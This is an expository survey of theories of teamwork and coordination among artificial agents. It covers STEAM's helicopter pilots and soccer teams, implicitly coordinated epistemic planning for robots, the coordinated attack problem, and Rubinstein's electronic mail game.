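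Most plans are only partial when work begins. Kate may have decided to make mushroom puffs but not chosen a recipe. Her plan then includes an intention to find one, and as she works out the steps, she weighs each against her existing commitments before adopting it. If nobody has taken on a task, the members intend that somebody do it, which may lead one to volunteer or to persuade another. If a step fails, the plan becomes less complete and the team may have to revise it. A team in changing conditions may never have a complete SharedPlan, so it has to keep deciding on its next step.

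### Helicopter teams that waited forever

Tambe's interest in these theories came from practical failures. He worked on software pilots for attack helicopters in a military training simulator, where the helicopters flew in companies of up to eight. A company flies to a holding point and waits while one or two scouts inspect the battle position. When the scouts report back, the rest move up and attack. The designers had given the pilots fixed coordination plans for each stage, which worked well enough with two or three pilots and a few enemy vehicles. In larger exercises in 1995 and 1996, the plans failed in ways nobody had anticipated.

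Tambe responded with STEAM, a set of 283 general rules for teamwork based mainly on joint intentions. His list of nine failures includes the six below.

| What went wrong | What STEAM does about it |
|---|---|
| The commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the company behind. | A pilot who finds that a team activity is over must make this mutually believed. |
| One pilot processed its orders early and set off while the others were still at base. | The pilots commit to the mission together before any of them starts. |
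| The only scout crashed into a hillside, and the company waited forever for its report. | The pilots infer that nobody can scout, and return to base. |
| The orders named no scout, and the company waited forever at the holding point. | The pilots notice the empty role, and another group volunteers. |
| One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, who planned a needless detour. | The pilot reports that the detour has become irrelevant. |
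| Two companies used the same radio channel, and one waited forever because its commander's first message was lost. | The leader repeats the message if the others do not reply in time. |

In the full procedure for starting a team activity, the leader announces it, the others confirm in turn, and they all begin once everyone has confirmed. During the activity, each pilot compares its observations with the conditions that would end it. For example, a pilot that sees enemy tanks on the way home broadcasts their position and says the route is no longer usable, rather than swerving away alone. The whole company can then evade the tanks together.

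STEAM also records how the activity depends on each member's role. Some activities need every role filled, while others can continue as long as one member is still performing. If a helicopter in an essential role crashes, the others look for a substitute whose current duties are not essential, and the substitute announces the change.

### When a message is worth sending

Announcing the start and end of every activity would flood the radio, and an enemy might be listening. STEAM therefore compares the cost of a message with the expected cost of silence. Suppose that a pilot learns a fact that ends a team activity. Let *B* be the team's benefit from ending it properly, *C*c the cost of a message, *C*mt the cost of miscoordination if some members don't know the fact, and τ the probability that the fact is not already common knowledge. If messages are reliable, speaking is worth *B* − *C*c. Silence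 is worth *B* − τ*C*mt on average. The pilot should therefore speak when

τ × *C*mt > *C*c

STEAM itself rates these quantities only as low, medium or high, but invented numbers show how the rule works. Let a message cost 2 units:

| What the pilot learns | τ | *C*mt | τ × *C*mt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company has reached a landmark, in clear weather | 0.05 | 20 | 1 | stay silent |
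| The company has reached a landmark, in fog | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | speak |
| Enemy tanks are on the route, in clear weather | 0.05 | 400 | 20 | speak |

The others have probably seen the tanks too, but a mistake would do so much harm that the pilot reports them anyway. If the enemy can intercept the radio and sending a message carries a penalty of 15, the pilot still reports the tanks but no longer reports the landmark in fog.

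A similar rule applies to starting an activity. The pilots skip the round of confirmations if they are probably already committed to it, for example because they have just finished the previous activity together and only one next step is possible.

Another version covers a pilot who is unsure whether the activity has to end. If δ is the probability that it does, and *C*n is the nuisance of a false alarm, the pilot ends the activity only when δ × τ × *C*mt > *C*c + (1 − δ) × *C*n. If δ is 0.25 for the tanks and *C*n is 8, the left side is 5 and the right side is 8, so the pilot does not call off the route. STEAM also has a weaker message that warns of a possible threat without ending the activity.

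The rule shows when the two robots at the passage can do without a radio. If they can see each other throughout, τ is close to 0 and a message would add almost nothing. But if the west robot's wheel jams out of sight, τ is close to 1, and the team may fail to cross if that robot sends no message.

### Results with and without messages

Tambe compared three kinds of helicopter team. *Balanced* pilots used the rule, *cautious* pilots always communicated, and *reckless* pilots spoke only when a mistake would have very serious consequences. He ran teams of four under six conditions that differed in factors such as visibility, who could hear the radio, and the penalty for sending a message. The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission every time, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. With more than six pilots, the cautious team's simulation could no longer run in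 real time.

Even under normal conditions, the reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position because nobody sent a message that the others needed but whose absence was rated only moderately harmful. When Tambe let all the pilots hear messages meant for the commander, the team reached the battle position but got stuck there.

In a second task, helicopters escorted troop transports. When events followed the plan, a reckless team completed the mission with one or two messages. When Tambe made the transports arrive late at the meeting point, the reckless team went wrong and the balanced team did not. For these experiments, Tambe reports message counts and whether the team completed its mission, not success rates over many runs, so the results don't show how often a nearly silent team fails.

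Soccer gives better statistics. STEAM's developers reused a little over a third of its rules in ISIS97, their team for the 1997 RoboCup. Tambe, Kaminka and colleagues, in *Two Fielded Teams and Two Experts* (1999), played this team and its successor, ISIS98, with and without messages. Their opponents included CMUnited-97, the team that Stone and Veloso had built around a locker-room agreement. The figures are average goal differences per game:

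| Team | Opponent | With messages | Without messages | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIS97 | Andhill97 | −3.38 | −4.36 | yes |
| ISIS97 | CMUnited-97 | +3.27 | +1.73 | yes |
| ISIS98 | Andhill97 | −1.53 | −2.13 | no |
| ISIS98 | CMUnited-97 | +4.04 | +3.91 | no |

Messages clearly helped the earlier team but not the later one. Tambe and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the players tracked the game. ISIS97's players knew only roughly where they and the ball were. One defender tended to stay near the goal, and from this known position could tell the others when the ball was far enough away for them to relax. ISIS98's players calculated their positions precisely, so they could see this for themselves. The result fits Tambe's rule, since better observation lowers τ and a message then adds less.

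### Are plans made in advance brittle?

Tambe concluded from the helicopter failures that "simply fitting individual agents with precomputed coordination plans will not do". His reasons were that designers cannot foresee every contingency and that plans written for one task are hard to reuse in another. STEAM's rules, by contrast, moved from the attack helicopters to the transports without additions. He estimated that reproducing STEAM's selective communication with special-purpose plans could have taken more than a hundred plans for the attack task alone.

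Stone and Veloso replied that a team can also agree in advance on flexible roles and rules for swapping them, and their team's wins over a rigid team support this. They have weaker evidence that the approach can be reused, although they did move it from simulated soccer to real soccer robots.

They also objected to theories of constant communication. A convoy has time to talk because the drive takes much longer than the conversation, but a soccer team may not. When one of their players asked the whole team a question, the staggered replies took about 2.5 seconds, long enough for a player to act 25 times. A team that collected confirmations before every joint move would spend much of the game waiting. STEAM avoids some of this waiting by skipping confirmations that are probably unnecessary. ISIS97 beat CMUnited-97 to third place at RoboCup-97, but a single game is little evidence for either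 theory, and both teams exchanged messages.

The two sides' evidence covers different failures. The helicopter exercises included crashed teammates, missing assignments, lost messages and private discoveries. But the original pilots did communicate, since their plan relied on a report from the scout. A more complete plan could have prevented several of the failures. For example, the pilots could have agreed that the next in rank would take over if they saw the scout crash. Such a rule would not have helped when the commander privately decided that the engagement was over, unless the others could see the commander leave and knew what it meant.

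In Stone and Veloso's games, players were sometimes out of position, left roles empty when they chased the ball, and faced recurring situations such as corner kicks. They could handle most of these by watching the field or listening to the referee. The games did not test how a team plays without messages, or what happens when a player breaks down and only that player knows.

Lost messages are a problem for both approaches, but a worse one for joint intentions. Levesque and colleagues assume that a team can always reach mutual belief eventually, and Palamara and colleagues assume a reliable channel. Tambe's leader repeats its announcements, but he concedes that reaching mutual belief over an uncertain channel remains notoriously difficult. Levesque and colleagues suggest one remedy, giving the joint goal an expiry date, but the team has to agree on the date in advance. Stone and Veloso's players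 can act without mutual belief, so a lost message may make them lose the ball but doesn't stop the team.

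## The view that each agent can plan for the whole team alone

Agents that have no prior agreement and cannot communicate can still reason about each other. In *independent planning*, each agent plans for the whole team by itself, does its own part, and expects the others to do theirs. An agent makes a new plan if another agent does something unexpected.

### What agents can infer from rationality

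In *Cooperation Without Communication* (1986), Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein studied how far such reasoning can go. They began with a basic form of rationality and added various assumptions about whether the agents' choices are independent. They also showed the advantages of applying rationality to an agent's whole decision procedure, not just to single actions.

Basic rationality is sometimes enough. Suppose that two robots have to clear boxes from two rooms, and each can move five boxes before its battery runs out. Room A holds six small boxes and room B holds four large ones. The west robot's gripper can lift only small boxes, while the east robot can lift both kinds. The team then clears this many boxes:

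| | East robot goes to A | East robot goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| West robot goes to A | 6 | 9 |
| West robot goes to B | 5 | 4 |

The west robot does better in room A whatever the east robot does. The east robot can work this out, so it goes to room B and the team clears nine boxes. The east robot needs this inference because it would do better in room A if the west robot were going to B.

If the west robot instead has a gripper that lifts both kinds of box, the team can clear nine boxes with either robot in room A, and each robot's best room depends on where the other goes. Both outcomes are consistent with rational choice, as at the narrow passage. Reasoning about decision procedures doesn't help here either. If the robots run the same program and it ignores any difference between them, they will go to the same room and clear at most six boxes. A program that uses a difference, such as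 their serial numbers, gives the robots a convention.

Agents can get further if they act one at a time and watch each other, since the first move can then break the tie.

### Plans that each agent will be able to follow

*Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (Engesser, Bolander and colleagues, 2017) defines the conditions a team plan must meet if nobody is going to distribute it to the agents. In the paper's example, Bob wants to borrow Anne's apartment while she is on vacation, and Anne is happy to lend it. Her plan could be that she puts the key under the doormat and Bob takes it and opens the door. These actions would get Bob in, but Anne can't count on him to do his part, because he won't know where the key is. In a better plan, she also calls Bob to tell him.

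In their definition, each action has one owner, the agent who carries it out. A plan is *implicitly coordinated* if the owner of each action will know, when its turn comes, that the action is possible and that it leads to a situation from which the rest of the plan works in the same sense. If the actions are *a*, *b* and so on, the condition has this form:

the owner of *a* knows that *a* is possible and will lead to a situation in which (the owner of *b* knows that *b* is possible and will lead to a situation in which (… the team has reached its goal))

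To check a plan, Anne has to shift her perspective to that of whoever acts next. Suppose the key is already under the mat and her plan is simply for Bob to take it:

1. Anne starts with the situations that she herself considers possible. There is only one, in which the key is under the mat.
2. The next action is Bob's, so she adds every situation that Bob could not tell apart from this one. That gives her a second situation, in which the key is somewhere else.
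3. She works out the result of Bob's action in both. In one he gets the key, and in the other he finds nothing.
4. Bob could not be sure of success, so she rejects the plan.

If Anne calls Bob first, the call rules out the situation in which the key is elsewhere. When she shifts to his perspective after the call, only one situation remains, and in it he gets the key. She doesn't have to tell him to look under the mat or open the door, because he can work that out himself. Neither of them makes the kind of commitment that joint intentions require.

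Engesser and colleagues use "implicit coordination" more broadly than in the example of the silent robots at the passage, because their use includes messages such as the phone call. Their agents may tell each other facts, and each announcement is an action in the plan with an owner and an effect. But the agents never negotiate or agree on the plan itself.

An agent doesn't need to know at the start that its action will work. In another example, agent 1 has a letter for agent 3 but can pass it only to agent 2. Only whoever receives the letter can see the address, so at first agent 2 doesn't know whether the letter is for itself or agent 3. Agent 1 can still plan for agent 2 to pass it on, since agent 2 will have read the address by then. Agent 2 can't be sure of this sequence in advance, but it can prepare a policy of keeping the letter if it is addressed to agent 2 and passing it on otherwise.

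### Two robots on four cells

Nebel, Bolander and colleagues (2019) apply the idea to path finding in *Implicitly Coordinated Multi-Agent Path Finding under Destination Uncertainty*. They had in mind settings such as a robot working alongside a person, or robots that don't share a communication channel.

In their smallest example, cells 1, 2 and 3 form a row, and cell 4 is a dead end attached to cell 2. Robot S starts in cell 1 and has to reach cell 3. Robot C starts in cell 3 and has to reach cell 2. A robot can move only to an empty neighbouring cell, so one of them has to get out of the way. Here are two plans that work:

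| Move | Five-move plan | Seven-move plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to cell 2 | S to cell 2 |
| 2 | C to cell 4 | S to cell 4 |
| 3 | S to cell 2 | C to cell 2 |
| 4 | S to cell 3 | C to cell 1 |
| 5 | C to cell 2 | S to cell 2 |
| 6 | | S to cell 3 |
| 7 | | C to cell 2 |

The robots move one at a time, in no fixed order. If several robots have plans that begin with their own move, one of them acts, as in a board game where the fastest player moves next. The others watch, then cross the move off their plans if they expected it, or replan from the new position if they didn't.

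If C has the five-move plan and S has the seven-move plan, each intends to go first. If C is faster, S sees C in cell 2 and has to replan. It can adopt the remaining four moves of the five-move plan, and both robots reach their destinations. If S is faster, C can adopt the remaining six moves of the seven-move plan. In both cases, the slower robot resolves the conflict by replanning after it sees the other's first move, without any exchange of messages.

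A robot acts only when it has a complete plan for reaching the goal from its current position, so it never makes the goal unreachable for the team, though the team can still fail in other ways.

### Lazy and eager agents

If the two robots swap plans, S waits for C to begin the counterpart of the seven-move plan, and C waits for S. Neither robot moves, so nothing changes and neither has a reason to replan. Nebel and colleagues call an agent *lazy* if it sometimes plans for another agent to act when it could have acted itself. Lazy agents can deadlock even though each of their plans would work.

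An *eager* agent chooses a plan in which it makes the next move whenever it can find one. Eager agents can't deadlock, because if one agent's plan has a teammate moving next, that plan is also available to the teammate, which will choose it or another plan in which it moves next.

But eagerness can make agents undo each other's work. *Better Eager Than Lazy?* (Bolander, Engesser and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a chess piece in the middle of a row of five cells. Agent 1 can only move the piece left and agent 2 can only move it right, one cell at a time. The team succeeds if the piece reaches either end. If both agents are eager, each always plans to move the piece in its own direction. If they happen to alternate, the piece goes back and forth between two cells forever.

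The robots can do the same on a map. Nebel and colleagues put S and C on opposite sides of a ring of eight cells and have them swap places:

1. S plans for both robots to go clockwise and takes a step.
2. C had planned to go counterclockwise. It makes a new plan in which S will step back, and takes a counterclockwise step itself.
3. S sees this, changes to a counterclockwise plan, and steps back to where it started.
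4. C now changes to a clockwise plan and steps back too.

Both robots are back where they started, and the four moves can repeat forever. No single plan includes the same position twice, so the loop arises because the robots keep changing plans.

The remedy is for agents to consider only the shortest plans. Among these, an *optimally eager* agent prefers one in which it moves next. In the chess piece example, each agent initially plans to move the piece two cells in its own direction. Once agent 1 has moved it left, one more step left reaches the goal, while agent 2 would need three steps to the right, so agent 2 leaves the next move to agent 1.

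On the ring, the shortest plan takes eight moves, four by each robot in the same direction. After S steps clockwise, finishing clockwise takes seven more moves, while going the other way takes nine because S must first step back, so C goes clockwise too.

Bolander and colleagues prove that optimally eager agents always succeed if the task is solvable and they all observe the same things. Their proof counts the remaining moves. Suppose the shortest plan has *n* moves. All the agents can work this out, so they each choose a plan with *n* moves, though their plans may differ. Optimally eager agents prefer shortest plans that begin with their own move, and at least one agent has such a plan available, so at least one agent intends to move next. After that move, the shortest plan has *n* − 1 moves, and all the agents can work this out too. The count falls by one with every move, so the team reaches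 its goal after exactly *n* moves.

An optimally eager agent often waits, despite its name. On the four cells, the only shortest plan has five moves and C goes first, so an optimally eager S stays in cell 1 until C is out of the way. A team can include one lazy agent without harm, provided that agent considers only shortest plans, but two lazy agents can deadlock. With only one, any other agent that has a shortest plan beginning with its own move will act, and if none does, the lazy agent has to.

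The proof also covers actions with several possible results, if every agent sees which result occurred and some policy is certain to reach the goal in a limited number of steps.

### The price of planning alone

Optimally eager agents need the shortest plan, which is hard to find. On an ordinary map, a planner can quickly find some plan for any number of robots, but deciding whether a plan exists with at most a given number of moves is NP-complete, as is finding a useful social law. Unlike the designer of a law, an independent planner may have to solve its problem again after every unexpected move.

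Nebel and colleagues avoid this with *conservative* agents. A conservative agent remembers every move so far, and any new plan it makes must start from the initial position and begin with exactly those moves. Since a plan may not visit the same position twice, the team can never return to an earlier position. On the ring, for example, C could not take the last of the four steps, because it would return both robots to the start. There are finitely many positions, so conservative eager agents always reach the goal eventually, however long the plans they choose.

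Getting there "eventually" can take a very long time. Suppose 11 robots each stand one step from their destinations with nothing in the way. Eleven moves would be enough, but these robots don't favor short plans. In the worst case, they step on and off their destinations until they have been through all 2,048 possible arrangements, which takes 2,047 moves, and they have to remember every arrangement.

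So agents that plan alone must either solve a series of NP-complete problems or accept that the work may take exponentially longer. If they could agree on one plan before setting out, they would avoid both, because any plan would do and each agent could follow it. Nebel and colleagues set out to do without such agreement, but they conclude that their results show the value of communicating about plans before execution starts.

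Reasoning about what others know can take a lot of computing time. Engesser and colleagues tested their planner on letters passed through random networks of agents. When each recipient learned the final address, as in the example above, planning took an average of 0.02 seconds with 10 agents and about 5 seconds with 50. When each recipient could check only whether the letter was for itself, the plan had to allow for visiting everyone, and the average rose from 0.02 seconds with 10 agents to 39 seconds with 30. They also tested the planner on a puzzle in which two card players must tell each other their hands in public without revealing any of their cards to a third player. The planner took about two hours to solve it, even though they had fixed the form of the first two announcements.

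*Epistemic planning*, or planning that takes account of what agents know, is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can tell for every task whether a plan exists. In *Implicit Coordination Using FOND Planning*, Engesser and Miller (2020) identify a large class of tasks for which it is decidable. In these tasks, agents may be uncertain about the initial situation and actions may have several possible results, but no action may make an agent more uncertain. Robots that move in plain view satisfy this condition, but Anne would violate it by moving the key while Bob is away.

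For tasks in this class, Engesser and Miller translate the problem into *fully observable nondeterministic* (FOND) planning, in which a single planner sees everything but can't predict the results of its actions. They use this unpredictability to represent shifts of perspective. For example, a robot that doesn't know where its teammate is heading can treat the destination as if it were about to be chosen at random, and look for a policy that works in every case. The translated problem is no harder than ordinary FOND planning, for which general-purpose planners exist. They tried this approach on path finding with unknown destinations.

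Epistemic planners are still hard to compare because they handle different classes of task. *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language* (Burigana and Fabiano, 2026) presents a common language for describing these tasks, for use in the epistemic planning track of a 2026 planning competition.

### When agents know different things

The proof that optimally eager agents succeed depends on every agent counting the same number of remaining moves, but agents with different information may count differently.

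Bolander and colleagues show how this can cause a deadlock even among eager agents. The chess piece is in cell 3, but agent 1 can't tell whether it is in cell 3 or 4, and agent 2 can't tell whether it is in cell 2 or 3. Agent 1 calculates that moving the piece right takes at most two moves and moving it left takes at most three, so its shortest plan is for agent 2 to move it. Agent 2's shortest plan is for agent 1 to move it, so both wait.

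The agents can solve this problem by measuring a plan's length from the perspective of whoever has to carry it out. Agent 1 would have to allow for three moves to the left, and agent 2 for three moves to the right, so the two plans are equally long. Because both agents are eager, they both then want to act, and after the first move they have no further difficulty.

The task becomes much harder if each agent knows of only one valid target. Suppose both agents see where the piece is and both end cells are valid targets, but agent 1 knows this only about the left end and agent 2 only about the right end. Agent 1 therefore knows of only one plan that will work, moving the piece left, and agent 2 knows only of moving it right. They may pull the piece back and forth forever. Making them lazier, more eager or better at planning can't help, because neither knows of another plan that will work.

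Bolander and colleagues use this example to prove that any group of two or more agents, whatever their type, can fail on some solvable task. The group may still succeed if one agent happens to move twice in a row and finishes the task. The result assumes that agents choose their actions from the present situation alone and learn nothing from how they got there.

### Robots with private destinations

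Agents with different information do better at path finding, which is a narrower problem. In a variant of the four-cell example, each robot knows its own destination but not the other's. C knows only that S is going to cell 3 or 4, and S knows only that C is going to cell 1 or 2. The true destinations are the same as before.

The five-move plan is no longer safe because it moves C into cell 4, which may be S's destination for all C knows. C leaves both of S's possible destinations open only if it waits in cell 1, and it can't get there until S moves out of the way. S can work this out by taking C's perspective, so it moves to cell 4 first. C then passes through to cell 1, S goes to cell 3, and C moves to cell 2. These are the moves of the seven-move plan. S must also announce that it has arrived, for instance by visibly powering down, so that C knows S will not need to move again. Because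 the destinations are private, the team needs two extra moves and an announcement.

Nebel and colleagues call the position with S in cell 4 and C in cell 1 a *stepping stone*. In such a position, one robot can reach any of its possible destinations without any other robot moving, and the others can finish the task whichever destination it goes to. Nebel and colleagues prove that a plan needs to branch on a robot's destination only at stepping stones. The number of moves needed to get from one position to another grows at most with the cube of the number of cells, and each robot needs at most one stepping stone. The whole plan therefore grows no faster than the fourth power of the number of cells.

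Optimally eager robots can still get stuck in a loop. Nebel and colleagues construct a map on which two robots return to their starting positions after four moves, each of which is the first step of a plan that the moving robot considers shortest. The robots take turns, and the one about to move counts at worst 14, 10, 14 and then 13 remaining actions. The count no longer falls with every move because a robot planning to go straight to its destination uses its knowledge of where that is, while its teammate has to allow for every destination the robot might have.

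The solution is to combine the two remedies: robots remember all past moves, as conservative agents do, and choose the shortest plan consistent with those moves. They then always succeed if the task is solvable, and in a reasonable number of moves. Suppose S has moved first. When C replans from the beginning, its plan has to start with S's move, so C has to take S's perspective from the outset. S doesn't know C's destination, so C must plan as if it didn't know it either. Once both robots have moved, they both plan from this shared, less informed perspective, and their counts agree again.

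This doesn't contradict the proof that no type of agent always succeeds. That proof is about agents who ignore the past, and its example is a task where the agents don't know what counts as success.

Private destinations also make planning harder. Deciding whether there is a plan within a given number of actions becomes *PSPACE-complete*. Problems in this class need a moderate amount of memory, but researchers believe they can take even longer to solve than NP-complete ones. The proof encodes logical statements of the form "for every *x* there is a *y* such that, for every *z*…" as a map. Robots with unknown destinations represent the "for every" parts, since a plan has to work wherever they are going, and robots that can choose where to stand aside represent the "there is" parts. The remaining robots can get through in time only if the statement is true.

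Such maps need many robots in a contrived arrangement. For a fixed number of robots, the time grows only as a power of the number of cells, but that power rises quickly as robots are added. It is at most the sixth power for two robots and the twelfth for three. On a map of 100 cells, those powers equal a trillion and a trillion trillion. Nebel and colleagues expect much shorter times in practice for two robots on simple maps, but they still doubt that the method suits robots that have to plan in real time.

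### Reading intentions from past moves

These agents learn nothing from a teammate's move except the teammate's new position. People infer much more from a move. For example, if someone at a junction walks past the left turn, an observer concludes that they aren't going left.

In *Some Thoughts on Forward Induction in Multi-Agent-Path Finding Under Destination Uncertainty*, Nebel explores what robots could gain from such inferences. His example has five cells in a row and a sixth attached to the middle one. Robot S starts in cell 2 and is going to cell 4, but robot C knows only that S is going to cell 1 or 4. C starts in cell 4 and is going to cell 2, but S knows only that C is going to cell 2 or 5.

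Without inferences, neither robot can find a plan that is sure to work. If S steps aside into cell 6, C can reach cell 2, but parking there would block S from cell 1. The same problem arises if C steps aside.

But if S were going to cell 1, it would have gone straight there and announced its arrival, since that takes a single move and leaves the row clear for C. C can conclude from S's detour that S is going to cell 4, so C moves to cell 2. S then leaves cell 6 and goes to cell 4, and the robots have solved a task that was impossible before.

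Wrong guesses could be disastrous, because a robot that has announced its arrival may not move again. Nebel therefore allows only what he calls *safe abduction*. For each of the mover's possible destinations, the observer compares the shortest plan that begins with the observed moves and the shortest plan that doesn't. It rules out a destination only if the plan that begins with the observed moves is longer. Everyone saw the moves and can make the same comparison, so it becomes common knowledge that the robot isn't going there.

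The same reasoning would end the tug-of-war over the chess piece. When agent 1 moves the piece left, agent 2 can infer that the left end is a target, because otherwise the move would only have made the task longer. Bolander and colleagues suggest this as further work.

A robot can sometimes show the others where it is going by staying still. Suppose C starts in cell 6 instead of cell 4. If it were going to cell 5, it could go there at once, so by staying put it could show that it is going to cell 2. But when robots act in no fixed order, a robot that is waiting on purpose looks the same as one that hasn't had a chance to move. To make the waiting visible, Nebel suggests an explicit "wait" action, or a step forward and back.

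The inference is safe only if the mover chooses shortest plans at every stage and the observer knows this. A robot that makes a detour as a signal also relies on its teammate to interpret it. If C doesn't draw the inference, it will still see no safe move, and S will have stepped aside for nothing. Nebel concludes that all the agents have to reason at the same level. Robots from a single designer can easily meet this condition, but then the designer has still given them a shared rule, though it is a rule for reasoning and not a plan.

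### One move at a time

Throughout this work, only one agent acts at a time, and the others see the result before any agent acts again. The model therefore excludes the collision that made the narrow passage dangerous, in which two robots enter the same cell at the same moment.

In the passage example, both orders of crossing are equally short, so optimally eager robots will both plan to go first. If they act one at a time, the faster one enters, the other sees this and waits, and both get across. If they act at the same time, both enter and collide. Lazy robots would both wait. Eagerness solved the deadlock only because the model had robots act one at a time, which ruled out collisions.

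Real robots fall somewhere in between. Suppose each robot sets off at a random moment within ten seconds and needs half a second to notice that the other has started. The chance that both set off before either notices is then about 10 percent. If noticing takes two seconds, the chance is 36 percent. Watching works well for breaking ties when robots notice each other's movements quickly, are slow to start, and can back out of a mistake.

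A designer could remove the risk by making the west robot optimally eager and the east robot optimally lazy. Both would then choose the plan where the west robot goes first, even if they had to choose at the same time. But this is the same as ranking the west robot above the east robot, as Boutilier's convention does, and someone has to arrange it beforehand.

Nebel and colleagues acknowledge that their model of execution may be unrealistic, and they leave open whether a workable version with parallel moves exists. Letting only one robot move at a time also wastes time, since robots at opposite ends of a warehouse could safely move simultaneously. The robots must also be able to see each other, which a bend in the passage would prevent.

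In *Token-based Execution Semantics for Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, Engesser, Mattmüller and colleagues analyse stricter turn-taking, in which agents pass around a single token and only its holder may act. They aim to deal with the endless executions that can occur even when every agent follows a plan it considers optimal. A token would also keep two robots from entering the passage at once, but the robots would have to agree in advance who holds it first and signal each handover during the work.

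## Must the plan be common knowledge?

If robots pass a token by radio and a handover message is lost, the sender has given up the token but the receiver doesn't know it has it. The receiver could acknowledge each message, but acknowledgements can also be lost. Computer scientists study this as the *coordinated attack problem*, which Jim Gray formalized in 1978. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

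### The coordinated attack problem

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses a version of the coordinated attack problem in which two divisions of an army camp on two hilltops with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals initially have no plan, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may get lost or be captured. On this night, the messenger gets through every time.

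General A proposes an attack at dawn. Each delivery then adds one level of knowledge and leaves the next one missing:

| Message delivered | What its receiver learns | What its sender doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A's proposal | A wants to attack at dawn | whether B received the proposal |
| B's acknowledgement | B received the proposal | whether A received the acknowledgement |
| A's reply | A received the acknowledgement | whether B received the reply |

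No number of delivered messages is enough to guarantee a joint attack. If some procedure did guarantee one, there would be a smallest number of deliveries after which both generals attack. That number can't be zero, because B would then know nothing of the attack. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would also attack if it had not. Since the procedure never lets one general attack alone, the other would then attack too, without having received the message. Both generals would therefore attack after one fewer delivery, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest.

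Halpern and Moses trace the failure to a lack of common knowledge. If a procedure guarantees that the generals attack together, then whenever they attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. When General A attacks, A would also attack in every other situation where A had the same information, and B attacks in all of these too. So A knows that both are attacking, and so does B. Since this is true whenever they attack, each also knows that the other knows it, and so on indefinitely.

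They then prove more generally that when any message may fail to arrive, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would also have been common knowledge with no messages delivered. The proof removes the messages one at a time, starting with the latest. At least one agent can't tell whether the latest message arrived, so common knowledge cannot depend on it.

Some tasks need only a few levels of knowledge. In the *muddy children* puzzle, several children can see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether any of them can prove they are muddy. If two are muddy, both say no the first time. Each then realises that the other must have seen a second muddy forehead, and both say yes the second time. Halpern and Moses show that *k* muddy children need *k* levels of "everyone knows" about the father's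 statement. Before he speaks, they have only *k* − 1. In the coordinated attack problem, no finite number of levels is enough.

### Plans made before parting

The theorem limits only the common knowledge that agents can gain from messages after they separate. If the generals meet beforehand and agree to attack at dawn on Tuesday, the plan is common knowledge and they need no messenger. The plan can also include changes tied to a public cue, like the soccer team's changes of formation. In Halpern and Moses's example, everyone can read a clock, so at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

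A change that one agent thinks of after parting, however, can never become common knowledge over the faulty channel. Suppose General A learns that enemy reinforcements will arrive on Monday night and wants to attack on Monday morning instead of Tuesday. Even proposing the change is risky, because if B receives the message, B can't tell whether A will attack on Monday or keep to Tuesday after hearing nothing back. The generals could protect the original plan by agreeing in advance to ignore all later messages, but then they could not react to the reinforcements.

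Changing the plan is less dangerous when the agents don't have to act at the same moment. Suppose the west robot has the first turn at the narrow passage but wants to give it up because a wheel has jammed. Only the west robot knows about the failure, and a joint intention would oblige it to tell the east robot. It can stay outside and radio the east robot to come through. The east robot crosses if the message arrives. Otherwise both robots wait, and the west robot can send the message again. A lost message can delay the robots but cannot cause a collision, because the west robot stays outside either way.

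### The electronic mail game

The generals demand certainty, but most agents would accept a small risk for a large enough gain. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that this is not always enough to save them. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, works through Rubinstein's *electronic mail game* with the payoffs below. A coin toss selects a good game or a bad one, and two players, Row and Column, each choose action A or B:

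| Player's own action | Bad game | Good game, other plays A | Good game, other plays B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −2 | −2 | 1 |

Only Row learns which game the coin has selected. If it is the good game, Row's computer automatically sends a message to Column's, and each computer answers every message it receives. Each message has a 10 percent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent and received, and chooses an action.

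It would seem sensible for both to play B after a few messages. But if it is common knowledge that both maximize their average payoff, neither ever does:

1. If Row's computer has sent nothing, the game is bad and Row plays A.
2. If Column has received nothing, the chance that the game is bad is 10/11, and the chance that it is good but the first message got lost is 1/11. Playing B is worth at most 1/11 − 20/11 = −19/11, so Column plays A.
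3. If Row has sent one message and received no answer, the chance that the message got lost is 10/19, and the chance that Column's answer did is 9/19. If the message got lost, Column plays A, as step 2 shows. Playing B is therefore worth at most 9/19 − 20/19 = −11/19, so Row plays A.
4. If Column has sent one answer and heard nothing more, the odds are the same as in step 3. A Row who received no answer plays A, so Column does too.

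The same argument applies to any number of messages, and a more reliable channel doesn't help. Even if only one message in a million gets lost, a player who receives no answer knows that either their own message or the answer was lost. The first is slightly more likely, because the answer can be lost only if the player's message arrived. So the chance that the other player is one step behind is always above one half.

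### How sure the agents need to be

A player in the good game should play B only if the probability that the other will play B is above 2/3, by the same arithmetic as at the narrow passage. Monderer and Samet (1989) used such probabilities to define a weaker version of common knowledge. A fact is *common p-belief* if everyone believes it with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone does so, and so on.

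In the electronic mail game, the fact that the game is good never becomes common *p*-belief for any *p* above 9/19 (about 0.47). Whatever number of messages the players treat as enough, a player who has only just reached it assigns a probability of 9/19 to the other having reached it too, which is less than the 2/3 they need.

They can reach it by turning off the automatic answers, which made things worse because a missing answer gave the players a reason for doubt. Suppose Row's computer sends a single message and Column's cannot reply. In the good game, Row believes with probability 0.9 that the message arrived. If it did, Column knows this for certain and also knows how confident Row is, so the arrival of the message is common 0.9-belief. If Row plays B whenever the game is good and Column plays B on receiving the message, Row gets 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 on average and Column gets 1 whenever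 the message arrives, so neither has a reason to do anything else. They still need to expect this of each other, since A is the better choice for anyone who expects the other to play A.

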